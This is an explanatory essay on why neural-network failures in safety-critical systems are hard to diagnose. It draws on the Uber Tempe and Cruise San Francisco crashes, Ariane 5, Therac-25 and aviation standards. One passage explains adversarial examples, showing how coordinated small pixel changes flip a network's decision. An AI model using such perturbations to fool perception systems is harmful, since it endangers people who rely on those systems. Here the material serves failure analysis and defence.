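# Explaining and diagnosing failures of neural networks in safety-critical systems

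## What has to be explained after a failure, and to whom

A safety-critical system, such as a brake, flight control or infusion pump, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. For decades engineers wrote the software in these systems line by line, but many newer systems contain neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples. When such a system hurts someone, or nearly does, people have to find out why it acted as it did, change it, and show that the change works.

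Driverless taxis are the most familiar case. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 3,000 cars in February 2026. They gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In medicine, a network may read head scans as they leave the scanner and move those with suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologist's list. If it misses a bleed, the patient waits in the ordinary queue.

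The aviation example is a research system that steers an aircraft along a runway. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, reports tests of it in a flight simulator. A network uses pictures from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. A simple hand-written controller turns those two numbers into rudder commands. Between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., simulated time, the aircraft usually stayed within 40 feet of the centre line. After 1 p.m. the success rate fell sharply. The training pictures showed the runway at 9 a.m., but in the afternoon the wing cast a shadow across it, and He and colleagues think this explains the drop.

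### Where networks sit in a driving system

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver, within set limits. Its tasks are perception (what is around the vehicle), prediction (where those things will go next) and planning (what path and speed to take).

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how the vehicle's software worked. The perception software combined laser, radar and camera data and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The prediction software gave most objects a likely goal, such as keeping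 to their lane, and used that goal and their earlier detected positions to predict their paths. If an object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions. It treated anything labelled "other" as standing still. The planning software changed the car's speed or path when a predicted path crossed the car's own. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

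The system had other parts besides those three stages. The car could drive itself only on routes that Uber had already mapped in detail. In emergencies it followed rules that engineers had written by hand rather than learned behaviour. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because it feared false alarms. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. The last safeguard was a human operator in the driver's seat.

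Newer designs put more of the work into fewer, larger networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that fuses camera, laser and radar data for quick reactions, and another, built with Google's Gemini model, that interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road. Both feed a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. The parts pass one another named items, such as objects and lanes, and also embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the system uses embeddings because nobody can list a set of variables that would be enough for driving well.

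Maps are one more input to the networks in Waymo's cars. A separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as AI-based too, so it may need explaining along with the networks whose paths it checks. According to Waymo's public description of its technology, the cars also have independent collision-avoidance systems and a second computer that can bring them to a safe stop.

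Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the car's software, which can use or discard the answers, but they do not steer the car. By Waymo's count, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. Other American operators also use remote assistance in some form, and Senator Markey's office asked seven companies about it in an inquiry that year. A wrong answer from a remote worker, an out-of-date map or a badly chosen braking rule can put a car where it should not be even when every network in it works as intended.

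### What a network computes

The basic piece of a network is a unit. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the total through a simple non-linear step, such as a cut-off. An invented pedestrian detector with only one unit shows the whole procedure:

score = 2 × contrast + 1 × height − 1

Contrast measures how strongly a figure stands out from the background, and height measures how tall it appears in the picture, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The car brakes if the score is above 0. A pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk has contrast 0.2 and height 0.5. The score is 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.1, so the car does not brake.

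Training, rather than a programmer, set the weights to 2 and 1 and the constant to −1. It showed the unit one labelled example after another and shifted these numbers slightly whenever the unit got one wrong. Suppose that just before the last training example the weights were 2.03 and 1.03 and the constant was −0.9. The example is a plastic bag with contrast 0.3 and height 0.3, labelled "do not brake". The score is 0.609 + 0.309 − 0.9 = 0.018, so the unit gets it wrong. A common training rule lowers each weight by a tenth of the input it multiplies, and the constant by a tenth. That gives 2, 1 and −1, and the bag now correctly scores −0.1. The pedestrian in the dark coat would have scored 0.021 before this step, and the car would have braked. The correction for the bag moved her score below zero, and someone looking at the bag example would have had no reason to expect that.

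Real networks stack millions of such units in layers, and each layer's output passes through a non-linear step before reaching the next. The runway network that He and colleagues tested uses the most common one, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a non-linear step, many layers could compute no more than a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Because negative values become zero, a unit can matter a great deal for one picture and contribute nothing for the next.

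Training on that scale works by the same small shifts, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates which way to move each weight. Waymo trains its driving software on labelled examples and also in simulation, with rewards and penalties for what the simulated car does. It also trains large "teacher" networks, then trains smaller "student" networks to reproduce their behaviour and runs the students in the cars. A flaw in a student may therefore come from its own training or from the teacher.

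### Failure, fault and cause

Engineers had settled much of the vocabulary for describing failures before neural networks became common. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A failure results from an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, and the error results from a fault.

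In the invented car example, the failure is that the car did not brake for a pedestrian. The score of −0.1 is the error. The fault is in the weights or, further back, in a training set with too few dimly lit people. The fault lay dormant on every earlier drive until someone in a dark coat crossed the road. If a separate collision-avoidance system had stopped the car, there would have been no failure to investigate, but the fault would have remained.

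Avižienis and colleagues call a fault the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". Raising the contrast weight from 2 to 3 would make the car brake for this pedestrian, but so would changing only the constant, from −1 to −0.8. The cause has to be adjudged because the failure alone doesn't show which number is flawed. That judgement depends on what else the detector is supposed to do.

Definitions of failure differ. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, define a failure as any case in which a system does not comply with its specification. The older, wider definition also includes cases in which the system meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe its job. The wider definition suits neural networks better, because no one can write down in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so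 training examples have to stand in for much of the specification.

A cause of a failure need not be a fault. By a standard test, which Elimelech and colleagues trace to the philosopher David Lewis, A is a cause of B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. The dark coat is a cause by this test, because at contrast 0.3 the score would have been 0.1 and the car would have braked. The weights are also a cause, as is the pedestrian's decision to cross where they did. Only some of these causes are flaws, and people can't change all of them.

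Investigators also need to distinguish general causes from the causes of a single event. Records from a whole fleet might show that dusk raises the risk of missing pedestrians, which helps predict failures, but they cannot establish that dusk caused a particular one. Elimelech and colleagues argue that explaining a failure requires looking back at the causes of that particular event, and that this analysis matters more as networks improve, because the remaining failures are rarer and less expected.

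### Who asks, and what they need

An engineer needs to repair the system, and so wants the failure traced to a cause that engineers can change. At Waymo, a program called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records. The company then generates better behaviour for the same events, trains the driving software on it, tests the result in simulation with the Critic checking the fix, and releases the new version once it has passed a safety review. As described, this process can run from start to finish without anyone establishing why the car drove badly. That may be good enough for the flagged event, but it gives less assurance about similar events that have not happened yet, because whoever generates the new training examples must decide which events count as similar.

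An accident investigator has to name a probable cause. In Tempe, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors were Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, the pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's inadequate oversight of testing. The findings list the software's inability to classify the pedestrian or predict her path as a limitation whose risk Uber had not managed, but it is not in the statement of probable cause. An engineer who read only that statement would not learn that the software discarded an object's history when it relabelled the object, or that the car would not brake hard for a crash it could no longer avoid. Uber changed both behaviours after the crash. The NTSB's choice is reasonable given its task of preventing accidents, because Uber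 expected an experimental system to make mistakes and relied on the operator to catch them.

A regulator needs grounds to allow or stop operation. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280, where a widely shared video showed a Waymo trying to pass officers who were holding back traffic. There were no injuries or collisions at the construction site, but Waymo's cars had kept driving into construction zones after the company took corrective action, and this repetition was the reason for the ban. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex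 road conditions. Even an exact account of what went wrong on Highway 101 would not meet that demand, because it covers whole kinds of situation.

Regulators elsewhere are still deciding what evidence to ask for. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Another EASA concept paper covers advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. Such systems would have no operator like the one in Tempe to whom investigators could attribute the probable cause.

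To have grounds for a claim, the injured person or their family needs to link the injury to something for which the maker or operator is legally responsible. The official investigation is of limited help, because the NTSB does not assign blame and US law bars the use of its accident report in a civil suit for damages. *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, written by a lawyer for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, defends this exclusion on the ground that an NTSB inquiry lacks the safeguards that give every party a voice in court. It adds that the lawyers in a lawsuit often have more time and money for a single accident than the agency does. When the accident involves a neural network, however, those lawyers also need the company's data. Uber gave the NTSB its recordings and a playback of the sensor data, but a claimant may have to fight for the same material.

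### The order of the work

All four depend on the same series of steps, though they stop at different ones. The first step is to gather the record, which for the invented car consists of the camera picture, the two input values, the score, the software version and what the brakes did. The second is to locate the part that failed. A score of −0.1 points to the detector, whereas a score of 0.3 with no braking would have pointed to the planner or the brakes.

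Explaining the failure comes after that, and means finding what in the picture and in the weights produced the score. One way is to change parts of the scene and rerun the software to find which elements are enough to reproduce the failure, or which prevent it when removed. Investigators then generalise from the results, concluding here that with these weights the car will not brake for any pedestrian of height 0.5 whose contrast is 0.25 or less, whatever the coat or the street.

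Only then do engineers know what a repair has to achieve, and they can retrain the network or edit its weights. To judge the repair, they must test the repaired network on the pedestrian in the dark coat, on similar pedestrians the car has never encountered, and on the plastic bag, which the car must still not brake for. The robotaxi recalls of 2025 and 2026 show how much can go wrong at this stage.

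## Why a network's decision is harder to explain than a control program's

### What a traced program gives an investigator

Engineers who write software for airliners keep a trail of documents that an investigator can later follow backwards. The main standard for this work is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. It grades software by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft, from level A, the most critical, to level E, which carries no objectives (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*).

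Engineers start with what the aircraft needs from the software and refine that into high-level requirements, then into low-level requirements precise enough to code from. Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew when it is low with the wheels up. The low-level requirement might be "if height is below 1,000 feet and the gear is not down, sound the warning". One or two lines of code implement this, and testers try heights of 999, 1,000 and 1,001 feet. NASA's software handbook explains that tracing from requirements to code exposes requirements that nobody coded, and tracing from code back to requirements exposes code that nobody asked for.

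The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 shows how useful such records are. The Ariane engineers also kept detailed specifications, code and records of their analyses, although DO-178C did not yet exist and does not cover rockets. About 37 seconds into the launch, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure back from the wreckage step by step.

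The rocket broke up because it was flying at more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air. Its engine nozzles had swung as far as they could go on commands from the main computer, which had interpreted a guidance unit's diagnostic message as flight data. The guidance unit had sent that message because it was shutting down. Its program had tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, but the number was larger than 32,767, the most such an integer can hold. The backup unit ran identical software and had stopped for the same reason no more than 72 milliseconds earlier.

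The number indicated how well the unit had aligned itself before launch, and it grew with horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, the rocket for which engineers had written the software. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 had needed it in case of a late hold in the countdown.

The Board confirmed this account by reading the memory of the recovered guidance units, reproducing the events in simulation and checking the code. It also learned why the conversion had no protection. Engineers had found seven variables that might overflow, but protected only four to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a wide margin. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification.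 The Board began work on 13 June and signed its report on 19 July.

The Board pointed out that the conversion error alone did not destroy the rocket. The specification required the processor to stop after any such error, because its designers were thinking of random hardware faults and expected a healthy backup to take over.

An explanation like this also applies to future flights. Any rocket whose alignment value exceeded 32,767 while that routine was running would have lost its guidance, and engineers could work out from a planned trajectory whether the value would exceed that limit. They also knew to check the two other unprotected variables next.

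### Where the trail stops in a network

SAE International, an engineering standards body, has been working with EUROCAE on a standard for machine learning in aircraft. According to their presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), engineers can trace conventional source code to functional requirements, but they cannot directly trace the low-level design that a machine develops for itself.

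The first requirements for a pedestrian detector are ordinary. The car must not hit pedestrians, so the software must detect them. The next document should define a pedestrian in terms of the camera picture, but developers have to use labelled examples instead. EASA (2026) makes the same point about aviation in general, where it may be hard to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next. Without that definition, an investigator has less to check the software against. On Ariane, anyone could check a value against the computer's limit of 32,767. If a detector gives a score of −0.1 to a person half hidden by a parked van, the investigator knows that the final answer was wrong, but no document specifies what the thousands of intermediate numbers should have been.

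A neural network's code only multiplies, adds and applies the non-linear step. The same instructions run whether the picture shows a pedestrian or an empty road, and whether the detector is good or bad. Under DO-178C, testers measure how much of the code their tests have run. Processing a single picture runs nearly all of a typical network's code, so the measure is almost useless as evidence about the detector. An investigator who reads the code will probably find it correct. By contrast, Uber's one-second braking delay in the Tempe crash was a rule that engineers had written, so they could find it, explain why they had added it, and remove it.

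Any rule the network follows lies in its weights, and each weight affects many decisions. Even in the invented pedestrian detector, which has only three learned numbers, changing one to correct a decision can make another decision wrong. With a contrast weight of 3, the car would brake for the pedestrian in the dark coat, but it would also brake for the plastic bag, whose score would rise from −0.1 to 0.2. Changing the constant to −0.8 instead has the same drawback, raising the bag's score to 0.1. By contrast, protecting the Ariane conversion would have taken a little computing time and left the other calculations unchanged. Researchers have found units and combinations of units with more recognisable roles in real networks, but these roles have to be discovered after training because nobody assigned them.

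Networks can also respond very differently to inputs that look the same to a person. A control program can change its behaviour suddenly too, as when the Ariane program could convert 32,767 but not 32,768, but that limit was at a known value. In a picture, small changes to many pixels can add up. For example, a unit might sum 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel changes by a hundredth of the full brightness range, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, each change raises the total by only 0.0001, but together they raise it by 1. A change of just over 0.1 was enough to make the invented car brake.

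Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) defines it as x′ = x + δ, where the network classifies x correctly, the size of δ stays below a set limit, and the network misclassifies x′. An attacker has to choose the direction of each pixel's change, because if each pixel moved up or down at random, most of the changes would cancel and the total would typically shift by about 0.01. Ordinary camera noise is therefore much less dangerous than a deliberate attack. Shadows and glare are not random noise, though, as the runway system's trouble after 1 p.m. suggests. Because small changes to an image can change the network's answer, an investigator may carefully reconstruct the scene without reproducing the failure, and a correct answer on a very similar picture doesn't rule out the network as the cause.

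The cause may also lie in training. The invented detector missed the pedestrian because its last training step corrected an error about a plastic bag. To discover that, an investigator would need the training examples, their labels, their order in training and a copy of the weights from just before the last step. Removing each of a million examples in turn and retraining would take a million training runs, and would still miss effects that depend on several examples together. EASA therefore treats a model's behaviour as inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. The causes of the Ariane loss also went back well before the flight, to what the partners had agreed about trajectories and margins, but people had made those decisions and could account for them. In the detector, training made contrast count twice as much as height without anyone deciding that it should.

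### Computing every step and knowing why

The network's owner can still read every weight. If the sensor data and the right software version survive, the owner can usually rerun the calculation and see what each unit produced. Ben Hmida and colleagues built a system that records a run as a graph, with a node for each unit's output and an edge for each weight. To learn which parts of a graph mattered, they compared the graphs of many normal inputs with those of many adversarial ones, and trained a second network on them.

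A detector with two units in its first layer is enough to separate the arithmetic from the reason. It uses the same two inputs as before:

A = 2 × contrast + height − 1, or 0 if that is negative

B = height − 2 × contrast, or 0 if that is negative

score = A + B − 0.2

The car again brakes if the score is above 0. Here are the results for four pedestrians, all of height 0.5:

| Contrast | A | B | Score | Does the car brake? |
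| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | Yes |

Suppose the car hits the pedestrian with contrast 0.2. Anyone can check that the network's arithmetic is correct, but that doesn't explain why the car failed to brake. The car would have braked if the pedestrian's coat had been either lighter, with contrast 0.4, or darker, with contrast 0.1, so the failure could be blamed on the coat being too dark or too light. An investigator who tried only lighter coats would conclude that the car misses people who blend into the background, which is false for the people who blend in most.

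The network's decision is hard to explain because the formula for its score changes as units switch on and off. While B is on and A is off, the score is height − 2 × contrast − 0.2, so extra contrast lowers it. While A is on and B is off, the score is 2 × contrast + height − 1.2, so extra contrast raises it. Each formula is exact but holds only for some of the pictures. Two units can have at most four on-off patterns, while a hundred can have up to 2^100 (about 10^30), although many of those may never occur. For any single picture, an engineer can write down the exact formula that a network of this type applied, with one coefficient for every pixel, but that formula may not hold for the next frame.

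A useful reason has to be much shorter than the calculation, and it has to predict what would happen in other cases. For the two-unit detector, the reason is that at height 0.5 the car fails to brake when contrast is from 0.15 to 0.35. This is easy to find because, with only two inputs, anyone can work through the whole range of contrast. Nobody can do that with a million pixels, so investigators have to choose what to vary. They can score the parts of the picture for their influence on the output, or change the scene and run the software again. Both methods can mislead, as changing the scene would for someone who tested the two-unit detector only with lighter coats.

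### Ordinary software can resist diagnosis too

A fair comparison should also include networks alongside less well-documented programs. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer that did not use a neural network. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and a long series of wrong or incomplete explanations for them.

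After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the manufacturer, AECL, could not reproduce the malfunction. It suspected a switch that reported the position of a turntable, which puts the right equipment in the path of the beam. AECL changed the design in September 1985 and claimed that the machine was safer by at least five orders of magnitude. In December, a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, overdosed a patient. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, given such an improvement, the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault.

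Two patients died after overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine after the first accident and found nothing. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error at will. The error occurred if she corrected the type of treatment and returned to the command line within eight seconds, while the machine was setting its magnets. Part of the software then missed the correction, so the screen displayed the new treatment while some of the machine's settings were still for the old one.

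AECL told clinics to disable the key operators used for such corrections, and began work on a permanent fix. In January 1987, before AECL had installed it, a different fault caused another overdose at Yakima. A set-up routine added 1 to a counter on each pass, and the software checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The one-byte counter could hold only 0 to 255, so it went back to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press "set" when the counter was at zero. An AECL manager said that the hardware and software changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this accident too. Leveson and Turner could not determine which software errors, if any, caused the other three accidents.

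Conventional code does not guarantee an explanation. One person wrote most of the Therac-25's software, in assembly language, with very little documentation and without the traceability that DO-178C requires. Still, both known faults were easy to describe once found. One depended on an eight-second window. The other depended on a counter that wrapped around at 256, and AECL could correct it by setting the counter to a fixed value instead of incrementing it. With a neural network, people may find the failing component quickly and still be unable to say what is wrong with it.

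Good records also have limits, because tracing code to a mistaken requirement only confirms that the programmers followed it. Leveson and Turner observe that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as conditions that nobody considered, rather than from errors in the code. Ariane's processor, for example, shut down exactly as specified. Holloway and Graydon likewise found that the case for DO-178C depends on sound system requirements and a separate safety process.

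Written rules that are simple to explain individually can also combine badly. In Tempe, Uber's relabelling rule delayed the software's recognition of the danger, and the braking rule then added another second. A program with 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs of rules that might interact, and no team tests them all. Ordinary software is still easier to explain than a network, but by less than the Ariane inquiry alone would suggest.

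### The case for models that people can read

Engineers could avoid the difficulty of explaining networks by not using them where lives are at stake. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin proposes using inherently interpretable models instead, such as a short list of rules or a points score, which are simple enough for people to follow directly.

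One argument against post-hoc explanations, which are produced after a decision, is that they don't always match the model. A simple explanation that always agreed with the complicated model could replace it. But if the explanation agrees only 90% of the time, someone relying on it in a particular case can't tell whether that case is in the other 10%. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it serves as its own explanation.

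Rudin also disputes the idea that people must give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. Simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the data is a table of meaningful variables. In one of Rudin's examples, a few short rules used age, sex and previous offences to predict whether someone would be arrested again. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that may draw on more than 130 factors.

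The brightness of one pixel in a camera image means nothing by itself, unlike a variable in a table, and few readable models can compete with deep networks at recognising objects from raw images. Rudin's group has tried to build some. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues trained a network to identify bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, so it can justify an answer by showing a similar wing or head. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was built on. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) then found that slight noise or image compression could change which parts the network treated as similar, even where a person would see no difference. People can see which parts are being compared, but an ordinary deep network still determines how similar they are.

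By 2026 the dispute was not settled, and aviation bodies were not requiring readable models. SAE International and EUROCAE accept in their draft that people cannot directly understand a complex learned design, and they restrict its use instead. The draft excludes systems that keep learning in service, and it stops at level C, so it offers no route to approval for the most critical functions. The two bodies had hoped to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's target is now 31 December. EASA asks for explanations suited to the safety and operational context, which does not rule out networks that nobody can read in full.

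Rudin's rule is persuasive for a hospital risk score calculated from a dozen measurements, but following it for detecting pedestrians in camera pictures would require something engineers do not yet know how to build at competitive accuracy. Engineers can still decide how much of a system to make from networks, and what information the networks pass on. In the runway system that He and colleagues tested, the network passes the controller two numbers with plain meanings. An investigator can compare them with the aircraft's true position and heading to see whether the network or the controller went wrong. Waymo's networks also pass one another embeddings, which have no plain meaning, so a wrong value is much harder to recognise.

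## Reconstructing the event and finding the part that failed

Investigators can compare a network's output with the truth, as they could for the runway system, only if somebody saved that output. They also need the sensor data that went in and the exact versions of the code and the weights, because companies update both often and a later version may handle the same scene correctly. The car in Tempe was running Uber's version 2018.071.3pl. Records of the commands to the brakes and steering, and of how each responded, show whether the hardware carried out the decision. If remote staff took part, investigators also need their messages and the times at which each side sent and received them.

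Intermediate outputs, such as an object's label, its predicted path and the car's plan, help engineers locate the failure. Engineers can often recompute these from the sensor data and the weights. Outputs saved during the event are better evidence, and engineers can check the recomputed ones against them.

Keeping all of this for every mile would be expensive. Uber's test vehicle had eleven cameras. If each took ten 2-megapixel pictures a second, at three bytes per pixel, they would produce 660 megabytes a second, or about 2.4 terabytes an hour, before compression. Keeping only short stretches around certain events is much cheaper, but somebody has to decide in advance which events matter and how long the stretches should be.

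A recording can also misrepresent the scene. In the video from the Tempe car, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost impossible to avoid. But NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see considerably better than the video suggested. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own recorders, which the investigators used to confirm Uber's data on how the car had moved. The investigators had only Uber's records for the labels and predicted paths.

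### Running the recording again

In log replay, engineers rerun the software on the sensor data recorded during an event. If the failure happens again, they can pause the replay at any moment and inspect what each part of the software produced. Sometimes the failure doesn't happen again, even with the right data and software version.

Timing is one reason a replay can differ from the original run. Suppose a camera sends a picture every 100 milliseconds and the perception software uses the latest one it has. On the road, the computer was busy, a picture arrived 5 milliseconds late, and the software used the previous one. In a replay on an idle office computer, the same picture arrives in time. A car travelling at 44 mph covers about two metres in 100 milliseconds, so the two runs use noticeably different views.

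Parallel hardware can produce different results from the same calculation. Graphics processors split a long sum among many small processors and may add the partial results in a different order each time. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the total. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. The differences inside a network are usually far smaller and rarely matter, but they can move a score across a threshold if it is already very close. In software like Uber's, which ignored an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, a label change caused this way would also have altered the predicted path.

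Data may also be missing because the recorder compressed the images or dropped some of them. Tracking software carries information forward from one moment to the next, so if the recording starts five seconds before a crash, the replay lacks anything the car had worked out earlier. Engineers can reduce these problems by recording the order in which data arrived, fixing the order in which numbers are added (which usually slows the calculation) and saving the tracking software's state at intervals. They should compare the replay's intermediate outputs with those recorded on the road before trusting it.

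When engineers replay a recorded event with changed software, the other road users don't react to what the car does differently. If the new version brakes two seconds earlier, a van that was following the car will continue as recorded and drive through it. A simulator can make the van brake, but the result then depends on how well it models van drivers. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the Tempe pedestrian and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Replaying the recorded data can test that claim up to the moment the car starts braking. Engineers can only guess what the pedestrian would have done next, though it probably would not have mattered because the car would have had more than four seconds to slow down.

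### Tempe, second by second

The NTSB's investigators used Uber's playback of the sensor data to build a timeline, and these are its main steps:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | The car's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
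| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

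The woman was walking across the road the whole time. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and then usually treated her as standing still. When a label lasted long enough for the software to record some new positions, it predicted that she would continue along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there usually would. In both cases, her predicted path stayed clear of the car until 1.5 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians.

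A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows that a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been just early enough for the car to stop. The car was then about 47 metres away, travelling at nearly 45 mph. Uber's limits let braking build up by 5 metres per second squared each second, to a maximum of 7, so the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop. The software detected an emergency 1.3 seconds later, when about 22 metres remained. By then the car could not have stopped within Uber's limits, even without the one-second delay.

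Harder braking might still have saved her. The car had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a steady speed, so the real result might have been worse.

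The changing labels were a failure of perception, but a person pushing a bicycle at night is an unusual sight, and engineers should expect a detector's output to be uncertain for some objects. Hand-written rules turned that uncertainty into a prediction that she would stay out of the car's path. Something had been in the road ahead for more than five seconds, and the car could have slowed down without identifying it.

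The safety operator was meant to catch such mistakes. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune. A camera inside the car recorded the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. With this camera, Uber could have supervised its operators better than it did.

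### San Francisco: a wrong label after the impact

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the event from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultants Exponent. Safety engineering recommendations were outside the scope of both reports, and parts of Exponent's are blacked out.

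The Cruise car was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both set off. A woman the Cruise car had been tracking for 30 seconds then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal. While she crossed the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. She cleared the lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The software's predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider collisions between other road users.

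The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. By then the Cruise car was tracking her only intermittently. It sent a braking command about half a second after she entered its lane, because its software had detected something in the road ahead, but the car still hit her at 18.6 mph.

The collision-detection software classed the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. It had stopped with the woman underneath, but it moved off again a twentieth of a second later and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because the software detected a wheel slipping, and otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. One camera had her legs in view throughout. An error in the map data also contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

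Cruise described the first impact as unavoidable. Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's calculation that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent also thought a human driver could not have reacted that fast. Whether the impact was avoidable depends on whether the car is judged against an attentive human driver or against what it could physically have done. There is less room for argument about the dragging, because Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking.

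Learned software played a larger part here than it had in Tempe, because a learned prediction contributed to the car speeding up and poor tracking left the car without a clear record of where the woman was. But Cruise had also chosen to let the car move by itself after hitting an object that might have been a person. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. If Cruise had made the car wait for them, they would probably have prevented the dragging, even though the software had mislabeled the collision.

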